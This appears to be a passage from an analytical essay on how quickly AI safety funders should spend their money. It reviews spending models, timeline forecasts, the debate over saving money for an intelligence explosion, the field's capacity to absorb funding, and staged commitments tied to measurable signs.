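A later check drew nearly all the inputs at random from ranges and gave lower rates. The best fixed rate was 4 to 6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. Cook used few samples and called the results preliminary. The results still support spending faster than funders did in 2022, but give much less support to a rate of 30%.

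### Millions or billions?

The model can include a "fire alarm", a moment when the funder learns exactly how much time is left and can spend part of its savings on last-minute work. One reader, who had built models of philanthropic spending, noticed that the value of money before and after the alarm depended on the unit used to measure money.

The problem comes from using different exponents for the two periods. Other things being equal, spending x produces x^0.3 units of research before the alarm and x^0.05 after it. Take $100 million:

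| Unit | x | Research before the alarm | Research after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millions of dollars | 100 | 3.98 | 1.26 |
| Billions of dollars | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

Money spent before the alarm achieves about three times as much as money spent after it when the amounts are counted in millions, but little more than half as much when they are counted in billions. The choice of unit doesn't change the amount of money, so at least one of these results must be wrong.

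Cook replied that the main results assumed no spending after the alarm, and that the model used units of millions, for which the smaller exponent has the intended effect. He planned to use one exponent for both periods and account for the difference with a multiplier. His reply resolves the problem for the main spending rates, but not for the finding that an alarm would improve the outcome by 36 to 56%. The random check avoids the problem because it used the same returns before and after the alarm.

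The reader thought the model had other mistakes large enough to make its numbers unreliable, and also questioned its assumption of a single funder. If one foundation spends faster, others may hold back, so each has to guess what the rest will do. Cook thought one funder was a fair approximation because people in AI safety share a goal. That may have been reasonable in 2022, but it will be less reasonable if many new donors arrive with different views about AI.

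### What the newest forecasts would change

Both models use outdated timelines. Cook and Corlouer's shortest timeline gave AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2030. Lifland and colleagues' November forecast is even earlier. In the toy model, the whole period until 2028 would be part of a single decision.

Nobody seems to have rerun either model with the new forecasts. The direction is clear, though, because Cook and Corlouer say that giving more weight to the next few years would raise the initial spending rate. For a rough idea of how much, we can turn recent forecasts into constant hazard rates and use the square-root formula, with investments growing by 5% a year:

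| Forecast | Hazard rate | Best share to spend each year |
|---|---|---|
| Ord: 20% within five years | 4% | 4% |
| Greenblatt: 50% within five years | 13% | 20% |
| Lifland and colleagues, low end: 35% before 2028 | 31% | 51% |
| Lifland and colleagues, high end: 65% before 2028 | 60% | 83% |

The forecasters are predicting different milestones, and none claims a constant hazard rate. The last two rows also assume no slowdown, so a funder that expects governments to intervene should use a lower rate. Even well-informed people's forecasts now vary so widely that the formula supports anything from a normal foundation budget to spending most of the money within a year.

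### Could the money be worth more later?

All these rates assume that money loses most of its value once AI arrives. In July 2026 Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson disputed this in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast conversation about early-stage research. They think that during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI, a foundation could hire AI systems instead of searching for scarce researchers. They also think a donor who takes powerful AI seriously could plausibly earn 10 to 100 times their money by investing, because markets haven't yet priced in powerful AI. They therefore argue for spending most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion rather than before it.

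Manifund, which runs a platform for charitable grants, replied in August with *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. In a draft Manifund had seen, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give away 5% of its budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks 30 to 50% would be better. Ignoring growth, that means giving away about 10 to 18% a year instead of 1.5%.

Manifund mainly argues that other donors' money will grow too. A donor with $1 billion might provide half of this year's funding. If AI shares rise tenfold, the donor will have $10 billion, but other money will also have grown and become available. Total giving could then reach $1 trillion a year, which would cut the donor's share from 50% to 1%. That total covers all philanthropy, so the donor's share of AI safety funding would probably fall less, but the argument applies to any donor whose investments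 do no better than other donors'.

In Cook and Corlouer's model, having ten times as much money from the start only about doubled the chance of success, from 32% to 67%. A funder who waits for a tenfold return also gives up spending in the early years, so they should expect a smaller gain.

In a comment on *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a reader quotes Mowshowitz calling the case for waiting "bonkers". He argues that by the time the savings are spent, we will either have lost or be winning with plenty of money available. This leaves out a third possibility, a period when the outcome is still open and AI systems can do useful safety work for anyone who pays. MacAskill and Davidson want to save for that period. In a fast takeoff it might last only months, and the funder would have to trust its AI workers before anyone had shown that such systems were safe.

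The money may also disappear. Cook and Corlouer counted $32 billion belonging to donors in the effective altruism movement. More than half of it was Sam Bankman-Fried's, and his company, FTX, collapsed less than three weeks after they published. Today much of the wealth behind AI safety depends on the value of AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely those companies are to lose 80% of their value within two years. One commenter on a draft reported an AI model's estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher. At 10%, the expected loss is 8% of the money invested in them. Another comment was that this may not matter much, because money would be less valuable if AI slowed down. But slow projects would then have more time to work, and funders could no longer afford them.

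In practice the two sides are closer than 5% and 50% suggest. MacAskill thinks some of the best spending now is on things that let donors give more effectively later, and Manifund says starting new organisations does this. MacAskill and Davidson also think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. MacAskill worries that the case could fail altogether if philanthropists can learn to spend large sums well only through years of practice.

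### How much can the field use?

Spending faster helps only if there are good projects to fund. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) presents a scenario in which money from OpenAI and Anthropic reaches donors. In its central case, funding available for AI safety rises to $6.8 billion in 2028, 31 times its 2025 level, but the field can responsibly use only $0.9 billion that year. Unused funding builds up to about $20 billion by 2032, and donors would have to hold it back, release it in stages or spend it on expanding the field. From 2033, the field can use the full yearly amount.

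Chuzeville says this scenario is not a forecast. Its limit for 2028 looks too low, because by a broader count private funders already expected to give nearly $1.8 billion in 2026, though that doesn't show the money would be used well. Still, the scenario shows that a funder could decide to spend half its money next year and be unable to do so sensibly.

Grantmakers disagree about what limits spending. Coefficient Giving says in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that it needs more staff to find and check projects. A commenter estimated that there was already one full-time grantmaker for every 28 people working on AI safety, or one for about every three average-sized organisations, and said this didn't sound like a shortage. A grantmaker replied that the ratio isn't very informative, because much of the job is finding founders and helping them start organisations. Hiring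 more grantmakers will also take time, since new ones need experienced managers.

A funder could instead check its grants less carefully. Another grantmaker at Coefficient Giving thinks AI safety funders have begun doing this over the past year. This makes sense when renewing a grant to a group with a good record, because a long investigation may not change the decision. It is riskier for new projects, because a bad grant can do harm beyond wasting money. One commenter pointed to Coefficient Giving's grant to OpenAI as a decision that looks terrible in hindsight. Easily available grants can also attract people who mainly want the money, and a reader of Cook and Corlouer worried that the field might get a reputation for extravagance. Cook and Corlouer's model can't include such harm, because extra spending in it always helps at least a little.

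Slow decisions also have drawbacks. *We need unhobbled donors* reports that good projects often wait three to six months for a funding decision. If AI could arrive within 18 months, a six-month wait could use up a third of the remaining time. Small donors who can decide quickly may be more useful than their share of the money suggests, especially if they support new groups that large foundations can expand later.

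### Which mistake costs more?

The square-root formula alone doesn't show that spending too slowly is worse than spending too fast, even though a catastrophe can't be undone. Without investment growth, the best share to spend is 36% if the hazard rate is 20% and 14% if it is 7%. A funder that plans for the wrong rate loses about 14% of what it could have achieved, whether it spends too fast or too slowly.

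So if one mistake is worse, the reason must be something the formula leaves out, possibly waste. If the hazard rate really is 20%, spending 36% a year is better than spending 14% only if the faster pace reduces the average grant's effectiveness by less than about 14%. A funder with a long list of good projects can probably keep the loss below that, but one that has to triple its budget with the same staff may not.

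The spending rate also affects what remains if AI arrives late. After ten years, a funder that spent 36% a year has about 1% of its money left, and one that spent 14% a year has 23%. The faster spender can then fund little, but the organisations it started may still exist, and other donors may support them. If every donor followed the same fast forecast, though, they would all run out of money at about the same time.

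If AI arrives early, a funder that spends slowly will still have most of its money. This matters less if money is still useful during a takeoff, as MacAskill and Davidson believe. If it isn't, early arrival is worse for a slow spender than late arrival is for a fast one, because a fast spender that runs short can at least hope for new donors.

### Commitments that depend on signs

Instead of choosing one rate for the next ten years, a funder can make staged commitments, which promise money in advance but release some of it only when a stated sign appears. For example, a foundation could spend 20% a year by default and agree to double that if independent measurements show that AI is speeding up research at several companies. If progress returns to its old pace for a year, the foundation could drop to 10% and extend its grants.

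Useful signs must appear early enough to act on, and outsiders must be able to check them. Coding uplift is one candidate, because fast and slow forecasts imply clearly different values for it by August 2027. Another is the share of research tasks that AI does at each level of automation, which Anthropic recently published and Lifland and colleagues used in one of their extrapolations. A new median forecast is less useful, because these forecasts moved later and then earlier again within about a year. Choosing thresholds in advance makes it harder for a foundation to explain away a sign it doesn't like.

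The extra money will help only if the funder has prepared to spend it. Cook and Corlouer guessed that a funder could use just a tenth of its savings after a fire alarm, because assets take time to sell and people may doubt the alarm. They also expected last-minute research to depend very little on money. So the funder should keep cash available, check grants in advance, and agree with organisations on how they would expand. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* extends the idea to charities that help people today, which could also prepare to spend everything quickly. One speculative suggestion was to buy mosquito nets that are much cheaper but last only a year.

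Recipients also need some certainty. Few researchers will leave a secure job for one that could disappear when a measurement changes. A funder could guarantee the first two or three years and attach conditions only to the money for expansion. That might also help ambitious founders, who, according to *We need unhobbled donors*, find it hard to get a credible promise of future funding.

How much a funder gains from waiting for signs depends on how uncertain it is about the arrival date. If the only possible hazard rates are 7% and 20%, it can spend about 22% of its budget a year and lose less than 4% of what it could have achieved in either case, so spending in stages would add little. If it takes both Ord's forecast and the high end of Lifland and colleagues' range seriously, the best compromise, assuming no investment growth, is to spend about 32% a year. It would then lose around 22% of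 what it could have achieved whichever forecast is right, which is a good reason to pay for better measurements and keep part of the budget flexible.
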